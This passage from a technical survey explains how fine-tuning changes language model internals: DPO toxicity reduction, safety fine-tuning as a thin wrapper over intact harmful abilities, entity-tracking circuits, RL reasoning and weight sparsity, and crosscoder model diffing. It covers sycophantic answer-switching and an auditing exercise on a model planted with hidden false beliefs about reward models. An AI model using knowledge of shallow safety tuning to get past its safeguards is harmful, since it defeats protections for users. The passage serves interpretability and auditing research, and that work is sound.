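(The scores for GPT-2 differ from those in the earlier study because the two teams used different classifiers.)

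The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral, and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. These percentages are approximate because the patching replaces activity that varies from word to word with a fixed average. But they are too low for the toxic neurons to be the main explanation, especially in the newer models.

The second experiment covers every neuron whose contribution along the toxicity direction fell during DPO. Yang and colleagues divide these neurons into four groups by whether the neuron's value vector points towards toxicity or away from it, and whether its activity was positive or negative before DPO. A neuron can reduce toxicity by adding less of a toxic vector or more of an opposing one. The earlier account covered only one of the four groups, toxic vectors with positive activity.

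Patching all four groups produced 85–94% of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma, and more than DPO's full effect in GPT-2 and Mistral. These results are less informative than they sound because the four groups contain over half of all the MLP neurons, and the team selected them because they had moved in the right direction. DPO moved the remaining neurons the other way, and leaving those out probably explains why patching could do better than DPO itself. The groups sort the changes by sign, but this grouping doesn't explain how DPO found those changes or how the neurons work together.

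A further experiment is better evidence that small, widespread shifts are enough to reduce toxicity. Yang and colleagues changed the activity of 55% of the neurons in each original model by only 1%, in the direction that reduces toxicity, without using any information from the tuned model. Toxicity fell at least as much as with DPO in all four models, and the quality of ordinary text declined slightly by one measure. DPO's own shifts may have more structure than these.

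The sorting also relies on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the team used three directions for GPT-2 medium, many value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one of them and away from it along another, so the neurons no longer fell into clear groups.

The re-analysis changes the explanation of how DPO reduces toxicity but still supports the view that the model keeps the old ability. The value vectors in all four models kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals, and Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked".

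### A change that acts mainly on unsafe requests

Toxicity is partly a matter of vocabulary, but whether a request is safe depends on its meaning. Asking how to design a cycle is harmless and asking how to design a bomb is dangerous, yet asking about the history of bombs is acceptable. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) created an artificial task with this property in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They generated strings from a grammar, as in the 2023 study, and the tokens before each string specified which operations to perform on it. Certain combinations of operation and string counted as unsafe. They trained a small transformer to follow all the instructions, then fine-tuned it to answer unsafe ones with a special empty token. They compared supervised training, DPO and unlearning, which also penalizes the unwanted answer.

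After each kind of fine-tuning, safe and unsafe inputs produced separate clusters of activity, especially in the later layers. For each input, the researchers measured

τ = distance to the average unsafe activity − distance to the average safe activity

which should be positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more than supervised training did.

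To find the cause, the team subtracted the weights of an MLP's first matrix before safety fine-tuning from those afterwards:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

A matrix can produce outputs only in certain directions. The output directions of ΔW lay largely outside those of the original matrix, much more so than after ordinary instruction fine-tuning. Inputs that ΔW acts on strongly therefore produce activity that the original matrix could not. ΔW had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones, which explains why the two separate. This fits the wrapper hypothesis and adds that the change can affect some inputs much more than others.

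If ΔW is responsible for refusals, making it larger should strengthen them. The team tested this by adding more than one full copy of ΔW to the original weights. The supervised model then refused more reliably, and its performance on safe inputs did not suffer.

A single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variance in the activity on unsafe inputs, compared with 12% on safe inputs. This difference may come partly from the set-up. The model had to give the same empty answer to every unsafe input, and it could do this while distinguishing little between them.

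The researchers also found separate clusters, and similar output directions for ΔW, when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3. The difference in weights between these versions is not due to safety training alone, because chat models also learn to hold conversations and follow instructions, and this training can add internal features of its own.

### Whether suppression stays shallow

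These studies fit a view that *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the "Surface Alignment Hypothesis" and describes as dominant. On this view, fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities from pretraining and changes their style, which would explain why about 1,000 examples can be enough to align a model. However, most of the evidence comes from comparing a model before fine-tuning with the same model at one or a few later points, and an ability that is intact after a short period of fine-tuning might still decay later.

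*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) followed this process over time in models that had learned an artificial grammar. The researchers fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of every six rules. The models quickly stopped using the omitted rules, but their internal representations changed much more slowly.

The slow change might have happened because training kept pushing down the deleted rules long after the model had stopped using them. To test this, the researchers stopped penalizing any token once its logit was more than 8 below the highest one, which makes it about 3,000 times less probable. The models then used the deleted rules at a small but steady rate, instead of less and less often. But the representations and the accuracy of a probe for part of the grammatical structure changed exactly as before, so the slow change has some other cause.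 The result also limits the wrapper hypothesis, because an ability can be suppressed quickly and still erode as fine-tuning continues.

The timing of suppression also matters. *DETER* (2026) compares suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining with unlearning it afterwards. When the models were later trained on medical text, the model that had unlearned the material showed a steep initial drop in loss. The models trained with suppression from pretraining needed substantially more training to reach an ordinary model's loss, even though the method had suppressed only some of the medical documents. Their general performance hardly suffered. The experiment doesn't show what differs inside the two kinds of model, but it suggests that suppression is shallow partly because developers usually add it after the model has learned the ability.

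## Fine-tuning that improves an ability: entity tracking and arithmetic circuits

When fine-tuning improves an ability, the model may have built a new circuit or may be making better use of an old one. The wrapper hypothesis makes the latter plausible, but it is based mostly on cases where fine-tuning suppressed something. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-7B, a 2023 language model from Meta that became better at keeping track of objects in boxes after further training on arithmetic. They concluded that the training had strengthened the existing circuit without changing how it works.

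### Which object is in which box

A prompt in this task might begin "The pen is in Box M, the lamp is in Box T", list the contents of five more boxes, and end with "Box T contains the". The correct next word is "lamp". Picking one of the seven objects at random gives an accuracy of 14%. The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the last sentence, so the model can't just find matching text and copy what follows. Nothing moves between boxes, which makes this a very simple form of entity tracking.

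To find the circuit, the team used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They worked backwards from the answer and found four groups of attention heads, which act in this order:

1. Structure readers act at the first mention of the box's letter and collect information about that part of the list.
2. Position detectors act at the letter in the question and pick up the position of the right object in the list.
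3. Position transmitters bring this position to the last word of the question.
4. Value fetchers, also at the last word, use the position to attend to the object and copy it into the answer.

The middle groups of heads pass on a position, not the name of the object or the letter of the box. To test this, the researchers copied activity from a run that asked about the third box into a run that had different objects and asked about the first box. The model then named the third object in the second run's list. If the heads had carried the object itself, the model would have named an object from the first run. The role of the structure readers is less certain, because the team inferred it only from where these heads attend.

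The circuit has 72 heads. The researchers tested it by overwriting all other heads with their average activity, leaving the MLPs intact. They did the same in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72-head circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
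| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size got at most 1% right. The old circuit therefore still works in the arithmetic models, and does better there than the whole base model did, but it doesn't account for their full accuracy. When the team searched Goat-7B afresh, they found a larger circuit:

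| Group | Heads in Llama-7B | Heads in Goat-7B | Heads in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 |

Prakash and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning adds components that do the same jobs. However, path patching only ranks heads and doesn't determine how many to keep. They started with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat-7B, then removed those that contributed less than 1%. Much of the difference in circuit size therefore comes from these starting numbers.

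Another result suggests that many of the extra heads were already useful before the arithmetic training. In the original Llama-7B, Goat's 175-head circuit by itself got 77% of the questions right, while the whole model got 66%. The team suspects that some heads outside the circuit work against the right answer. If so, fine-tuning may have helped partly by reducing this interference.

### Copying activity from the tuned model into the base model

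The team located the improvement with a new method, cross-model activation patching. It runs two models on the same input and copies a component's activations from one model into the same component of the other.

Copying the output of Goat's value fetchers into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to Goat's level. Copying the output of the position transmitters also raised it substantially, but by less. The same was true when the output came from FLoat-7B.

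This is better evidence for a shared mechanism than the overlap between heads, because the base model could use the tuned model's activity directly. Two unrelated circuits would probably encode their information differently, so copying activity from one to the other would hurt performance. The experiment is less informative about where the improvement starts, because value fetchers act last and their output also reflects any improvement in the groups before them. The result for the transmitters indicates that at least part of the improvement arises before the value fetchers.

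### Arithmetic that the base model could not do

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that such studies use general training data or tasks the model can already do. They chose five kinds of mathematics problem on which Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, initially got 16–40% right. They then fine-tuned the model on each kind.

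They also examined the connections between components, called edges. To measure how much an edge matters, one could patch it alone and see how the output changes, but there are too many edges to test one by one. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together. The researcher runs the model on a normal problem and a corrupted one, for instance with the plus sign changed to a minus, and records the activity e that each edge carries. The score of an edge is

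|(e(corrupted) − e(normal)) · average of ∇L|

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to this activity. If the activity changes by 2 and the average gradient in that direction is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. Wang and colleagues averaged the gradient over five steps between the two runs, since a gradient at a single point can be close to zero even when the edge matters. They kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit.

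During fine-tuning, edges entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate of components. Most of these edge changes were in the middle layers, and they became rarer as accuracy improved. The pattern was the same with full fine-tuning and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates new circuits mainly by rewiring existing components, and they contrast this with the earlier finding that fine-tuning only adds some components.

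Part of this difference between edges and components follows from how circuits are defined. A component normally counts as part of a circuit if at least one of its edges does, so a component with ten edges could lose nine and still count as unchanged. Random errors in the scores would therefore also change more edges than components.

The circuits found before fine-tuning reproduced at least 77% of the base model's behaviour on the five main tasks, but most of the base model's answers were wrong. These circuits largely explain how the model gets the problems wrong, so it isn't surprising that a model that solves them uses different connections.

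### Using the circuit to guide LoRA

Wang and colleagues then used the edge changes to improve fine-tuning. Their method, CircuitLoRA, finds the five layers whose edges changed most and gives them a higher LoRA rank than the others. The table compares a version with rank 32 in these layers and rank 8 elsewhere with two alternatives:

| Task | Base model | LoRA, rank 16 everywhere | Higher rank in random layers | CircuitLoRA |
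|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 92.2% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% |

CircuitLoRA trained slightly fewer weights than ordinary LoRA in this comparison. The researchers report that, across their experiments, it outperformed LoRA with a similar number of trained weights by an average of 2.46%.

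The choice of layers probably matters, given the random-layer control, but the learning rate may also have contributed. On sequences, where the gain was largest, the selected layers trained at twice the learning rate of ordinary LoRA. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the random layers also used the higher rate.

Finding the layers also requires a circuit from the fine-tuned model, so someone has to fine-tune the model once before using the method. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to avoid this by training briefly on 1% of the data and extrapolating which parts will matter later. They argue that parts located before training can be misleading, especially on new tasks, because the model doesn't yet have the mechanism researchers are looking for.

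### Long training, corrupted data and recovery

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) followed a well-known circuit in GPT-2-small through up to 100 epochs of fine-tuning. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the park, Ann gave a book to". Some attention heads detect that Ann's name occurs twice, and inhibition heads steer attention away from it. Name movers then copy the other name, Tom, into the answer, while negative name movers lower the score of the right name.

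The logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by an average of 3.55 before fine-tuning, 11.56 after 3 epochs and 26.83 after 100. Most of the increase came from heads in the original circuit, which performed the same functions more strongly. New heads contributed about 2.2 to the difference after 3 epochs and 0.4 after 100. Some heads that had only been backups for the name movers became regular name movers, and even the negative name movers grew stronger.

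This supports the claim that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms, but the model had little room to improve on this task. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 already gets about 98% of these sentences right. A lead of 3.55 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one, so a larger lead mostly makes the model more confident.

Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on sentences with wrong endings. When the endings used the repeated name, the average lead fell to −11.06 after 5 epochs. The name movers began copying the repeated name, and the negative name movers began suppressing it. When the endings used random names, the inhibition heads began to suppress both names. After 3 epochs the model still favoured the right name, but only slightly. In one example, the right name had a logit of 21.70, and the next-highest name, which wasn't in the sentence,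 had 21.40.

The team copied attention patterns from the corrupted model into the original to locate the damage. The heads whose copied patterns hurt performance most were mainly those of the original circuit. Training on corrupted data thus changed specific existing heads more than it built a separate mechanism for wrong answers.

A few epochs of training on correct sentences restored performance and produced circuits similar to the original. The team calls this ability to recover "neuroplasticity". They found the same strengthening, local damage and recovery in a second task, in which the model completes a year so that a war ends after it starts.

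The evidence for recovery is weaker than for the other two findings. The restored circuits had faithfulness scores of 95% and 96%, but these scores measure how well the circuits explain the retrained models, not how closely they match the original circuit. Quick recovery also doesn't prove that the old mechanism survived the corruption, because retraining on correct sentences teaches the task again. Jain and colleagues handled this problem in their grammar networks by comparing retraining with learning the task for the first time.

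### How the measures affect the result

A cut-off turns an edge's continuous score into a yes-or-no decision about whether the edge belongs to the circuit. An edge that scores just above the cut-off before fine-tuning and just below it afterwards counts as removed, even if its score hardly changed. If an edge was already above the cut-off, it counts as unchanged even when its strength doubles. Comparing only which parts belong to a circuit can therefore exaggerate small changes and miss the strengthening that Chhabra and colleagues observed.

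The overlap also depends on how many edges one keeps. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit for two-step problems, such as (61 − 45) × 45, with the combined circuits for the two separate steps. The two shared 69% of their top 100 edges, 52% of their top 500 and 47% of their top 1,000. All three figures are higher than those for addition and multiplication circuits, so the comparison is still useful, but a single percentage means little without such a control.

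The three studies also define faithfulness differently. Prakash and colleagues compare accuracy, Chhabra and colleagues compare how far the right answer leads, and Wang and colleagues measure the distance between whole probability distributions. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 in the full model and by 1 in the circuit. The circuit is then perfectly faithful by accuracy but only 25% faithful by the size of the lead. Average accuracy is an especially loose standard, because a circuit could match the model's 66% while getting different questions right.

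A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still be incomplete. Removing the value fetcher heads from the 72-head circuit reduces its accuracy to zero, but removing them from the whole Llama-7B leaves 19%, so heads outside the circuit must be able to do some of the same work.

### Task, method or starting skill

The conclusions of Prakash and Wang conflict less than they seem to, because a model can keep using the same components while the connections between them change. Prakash and colleagues measured only which heads were involved and what they did. The studies also differ in the task, the model's starting skill, and whether the training data contained the task itself, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

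Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, applied one method to tasks with different starting accuracies in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They measured the effect I of every edge on the output, and added up the changes during fine-tuning:

Σ |I(after) − I(before)|

Circuits changed more on tasks that the model had not mastered, so starting skill seems to matter. But they also changed substantially on a task where the model began with more than 85% accuracy, and even when it began with 100%. The choice of measure probably explains part of this. If fine-tuning doubled the effect of every edge in a circuit, the sum would be large even though the circuit was the same. But the measure can't explain all of the change, since Chen and colleagues report that many important components were replaced.

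The type of task is a less likely explanation for the stable circuit in Llama-7B. Chen and colleagues found that attention changed more than the MLPs, and that tasks relying on attention were especially prone to change. Entity tracking relies on attention, so its circuit should have been one of the less stable ones.

A model can score low at first even when it already has the necessary parts. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied questions where a text in the prompt contradicts what the model has memorized. After DPO, Qwen2.5-3B followed the text in 96% of decisive answers, up from 36%. The eight heads that mattered most were the same before and after. The model could already read the text and mainly had to learn to follow it rather than what it had memorized. Unfamiliar arithmetic, by contrast, may require steps that the model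 can't yet perform.

Gupta and Gupta warn that even unrelated tasks can share many heads, so they checked their result in other ways. None of the eight heads was among the top eight for a task that required recalling facts, and removing them barely affected that task. In the 1.5B model's activations before DPO, they also found a direction that separates following the text from following memory. Adding it to the starting model's activations produced 35% of DPO's gain, and subtracting it from the DPO model's activations removed most of the gain. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't show that the mechanism came from pretraining.

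### Evidence from larger and newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Prakash and colleagues' full comparison on a larger model, but several studies from 2026 test parts of it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found the same four groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B, though they did not compare it with its base model. They also added instructions that put new objects into boxes. The circuits for the original and new objects shared few structure readers, even though these heads were the most interchangeable of the four groups. Low overlap therefore doesn't prove that a model uses a new mechanism, because different heads can perform the same function.

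Behavioural tests suggest that some gains on entity-tracking tasks reflect better question answering rather than better tracking. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), instruction tuning raised the scores of OLMo 2 models by up to 52.4 percentage points when the task had a question-and-answer format. It did not help on an implicit version of the task, where the 1B model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

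The closest counterpart to cross-model patching in newer models concerns a bias rather than an ability. Many models abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that the attention heads responsible already exist in base models, and that the final stage of reinforcement learning usually makes models more susceptible to suggestions. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions before and after this stage, which moved each version 61–73% of the way towards the other's susceptibility to suggested answers.

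The first control for Tulu-3-8B failed because some random sets of six layers had about as much effect, but these sets included a layer with an important head for the behaviour. In a second round that excluded the layers already linked to the behaviour, every random set moved less than 30% of the difference. The experiment is good evidence that a late stage of training changed how the model uses an existing circuit, at least at this size. In the 70B version of Tulu-3, the final stage didn't change susceptibility, but it also changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B version, so this is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

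## Training models to reason: new skills or new use of old ones

Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer. Developers train them in two main ways. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the answers, for instance against a known solution. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The other is distillation, supervised fine-tuning on working written by another reasoning model. Reinforcement learning trains a model only on text it wrote itself, while distillation can show it steps it would never have written.

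### A backtracking direction in the base model

Reasoning models often backtrack, which means they drop a line of thought, typically with the word "Wait", and try another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it trained by distillation. The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. The team made a steering vector by averaging the layer 10 activations shortly before those sentences and subtracting the average over the text as a whole. The best vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

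They made one vector from the tuned model's activity and another from the base model's activity on the same text. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Either vector reliably made the tuned model backtrack more, and the two worked about equally well. Neither made the base model backtrack at all. (The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in graphs.) The base model therefore already represents something that triggers backtracking only after tuning.

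It is unclear what the vector represents. It does not directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but". It is active through much of the text, often without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks without it, so Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several cues. They measure backtracking by the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm", which is imperfect. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences flagged by this kind of measure as backtracking when there was no steering, but only 48% at the strongest steering they checked. Some of the measured increase may therefore come from the model using these words without backtracking.

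### Steering a base model at selected moments

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a reasoning model's advantage inside its base model. Their method has three steps:

1. A very small sparse autoencoder, with 5–15 features, sorts the reasoning model's sentences into types of reasoning step.
2. For each type, the researchers train a steering vector for the base model. They use the places where the two models would write different tokens, and adjust the vector to make the base model write the reasoning model's token.
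3. The base model solves new problems while the reasoning model reads along. Where the two disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activity selects a vector, and the base model writes the token with that vector added.

The share recovered is the steered model's gain over the base model, divided by the reasoning model's gain. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B got 61.1% right, the steered version 81.8%, and the reasoning model ORZ-32B 95.8%. Steering therefore recovered 20.7 of 34.7 percentage points, or about 60%. The table gives this share for all nine pairs of models, on MATH500, on the school word problems of GSM8K, and on 1,000 further problems from the collection behind MATH500:

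| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Further problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| ORZ-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| ORZ-7B | reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| ORZ-32B | reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill-8B | distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
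| R1-Distill-14B | distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues report averages of 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. (The second figure seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled models average about 8%.) They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

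The average of 76% is high in large part because of the two smallest models, whose reasoning versions gained only 9–24 points on the competition problems. For the two larger models, steering recovered about half to 60% of the gain on these problems, so much of the gain could still come from skills that the base model lacked.

Even the recovered part has more than one possible explanation. The base model might already have the skill and only need a signal for when to use it. But the reasoning model also chooses the type of step, and where it disagrees with the base model, the base model may be about to make a mistake. Detecting a mistake is arguably a skill in itself, not just a matter of timing. The vectors could also supply some of the skill, because they were trained with the reasoning model's own tokens as the target. Venhoff and colleagues point out that a handful of vectors, applied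 to 5–12% of tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning, can't contain the answers, but a general habit such as checking a result takes far less information than an answer does.

The control experiments covered ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, for which the full method recovered about 77% on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the type of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Steering at random places recovered nothing in the smaller model but 28% in the larger one. The choice of vector, its direction and its timing therefore all contribute, but the controls don't show how much of the skill was in the base model before the vectors were trained.

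The distillation result is similarly ambiguous. The researchers acknowledge that they may have failed to find good vectors. But the result agrees with the backtracking study, in which Ward and colleagues examined R1-Distill-8B and its base. There too, steering failed to make the base model behave like the tuned one.

### How many weights change

If reinforcement learning affects only when a model uses its existing skills, it might need to change very few weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only about 5–30% of the weights had changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 14% had changed after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94%. When the team repeated reinforcement learning on only the weights that had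 changed, the model performed at least as well as it had after full training.

They attribute the difference mainly to the training text. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so learning from them requires only small adjustments. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers also left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

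However, whether a weight counts as unchanged depends on how the computer stores it. These models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that loses any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, show that most updates are lost this way at the low learning rates typical of reinforcement learning. With the Adam optimizer, a step moves a weight by about the learning rate, here 0.000003. A weight of 0.01 must move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes, which takes about 13 steps in the same direction. In their runs, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same stored value.

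This effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) used supervised training and DPO on a small model whose weights were kept only in bfloat16. Between 36% and 99% of the weights never changed, depending on the learning rate.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared the released models again, using a test designed for bfloat16. Reinforcement learning had left 36–92% of weights unchanged, still far more than supervised training had, but most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They think rounding is only part of the explanation, because separate runs from the same base model changed the same weights more often than chance would predict. They argue that the structure of the pretrained network steers changes towards certain weights, and rounding hides the small changes elsewhere. Runs that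 change overlapping sets of weights don't necessarily find the same solution. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that updates from different reinforcement learning runs, unlike those from supervised training, do not converge on shared main directions.

The optimizer has an even larger effect. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent when training Qwen3-8B. Average scores on six benchmarks were almost identical, 55.8% and 55.6%, but the share of changed weights fell from about 9% to less than 0.02%. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients. The rank of the changes also fell, from 88% of the maximum to 26%. Since models with nearly equal scores can differ this much, neither the number of changed weights nor the rank is enough to tell what a model has learned.

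A small change to a model's weights can still have a large effect. In the compiled counter, deleting one weight restored much of an old ability. Shiromani compared updates from reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with random changes of the same size. The reinforcement learning updates changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size, compared with 15% for supervised fine-tuning. But they affected the model's output probabilities about 400 to 1,500 times as much as random changes did, while the supervised fine-tuning updates had about five times the effect of random changes.

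### Evidence that training mostly draws out existing skills

A more direct approach is to give the base model many attempts. The measure pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning often improved pass@k only for small k, and that the base model often did better for large k. This suggests that training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while making its solutions somewhat less varied.

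Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found the same pattern on a small scale. They took 29 word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only after reinforcement learning, and the base model solved each one at least once in 64 tries.

They also trained one sparse autoencoder on the activity of a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at all stages of its training, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly responded to formatting, such as line breaks between steps and the marks around formulas. Adding these features to the starting model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, so most of the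 gain came from better formatting. Another 2,000 training steps raised the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the early result is a poor guide to what longer training can do.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about small models that learned Tic-Tac-Toe by reinforcement learning. The models used cues in the prompt more heavily, and the study found no new higher-order concepts, though it tested for only seven.

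*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) argues for the same view on the grounds that the weights move in nearly straight lines during training. This seems like weak evidence, since a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights. The modulo-113 network also changed gradually, and it learned an algorithm it didn't have at the start.

### Building new procedures from old steps

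Researchers need to know what a model saw in pretraining to tell a new strategy from a rare old one. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled the pretraining data by using an artificial grammar. They trained a transformer on chains of single replacements, such as "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a given letter. Solving harder problems one replacement at a time would have exceeded the 256-token limit, so the model had to find shortcuts. One valid shortcut combines the two rules above by replacing "bae" directly with "a".

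On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 tries. It first improved at single replacements and later switched to shortcuts, which it reused on new problems.

Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts worked less well, and the reason lies in how GRPO treats failures. Suppose n of G attempts at a problem succeed, and a certain step appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. GRPO then makes the step more or less likely in proportion to

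k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, a step that appears in 3 successes and 3 failures scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so it becomes more common. An invalid step that appears in 1 success and 6 failures scores 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and becomes rarer. Fine-tuning on successes alone would teach the model both steps.

The team then trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved circuits that required shortcuts, even in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, with 16 tries per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly used a kind of shortcut that training had never required on 7 of 9 circuits, which counts against the idea that it had only memorized rewarded steps.

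Abdulsalam and colleagues classified the steps that the models wrote, not the computation behind them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines internal features. It reports 13 whose scores for reasoning were near zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end, and presents them as direct evidence that training builds new reasoning behaviours. But a feature can be inactive because nothing has triggered it, so this result doesn't rule out that the base model already had the mechanisms for these behaviours.

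The dispute is partly about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new composite abilities by improving the simpler skills they consist of. Suppose a problem takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right half the time solves the problem about once in 1,000 tries. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves it about 60% of the time, even though it could already do each step some of the time. Calling this mere elicitation seems to understate the change, since the model now usually solves a problem it almost never solved before.

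The pretrained model still needs to have the component skills in a usable form. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two pretraining sets in which replacements that shorten the string were about equally common, but in one set these replacements more often followed each other in chains. Reinforcement learning produced many more shortcuts after pretraining on that set, so practising the separate steps was not enough.

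## Comparing a tuned model with its base by their internal features

In the cases so far, researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, such as counting, toxicity or backtracking. But someone checking a newly tuned model often doesn't know what has changed, and tests only cover behaviours that somebody thought to test. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which teams of auditors had to discover what was hidden in a model. Its developers had planted 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

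Model diffing compares a tuned model with its base so that researchers can focus on what changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) likens this to programmers reviewing only the changes in a new version of a program. This should be easier than explaining the whole model if fine-tuning leaves most of it unchanged, as the evidence on wrappers and entity tracking suggests.

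### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that reads two models at once. Both models process the same text. From their activity h at one layer, the crosscoder computes a single list of feature activities f₁, f₂ and so on. It then rebuilds each model's activity from this list, using a separate set of vectors for each model (and a constant, omitted here):

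ĥ(base) = Σ fᵢ dᵢ(base)

ĥ(tuned) = Σ fᵢ dᵢ(tuned)

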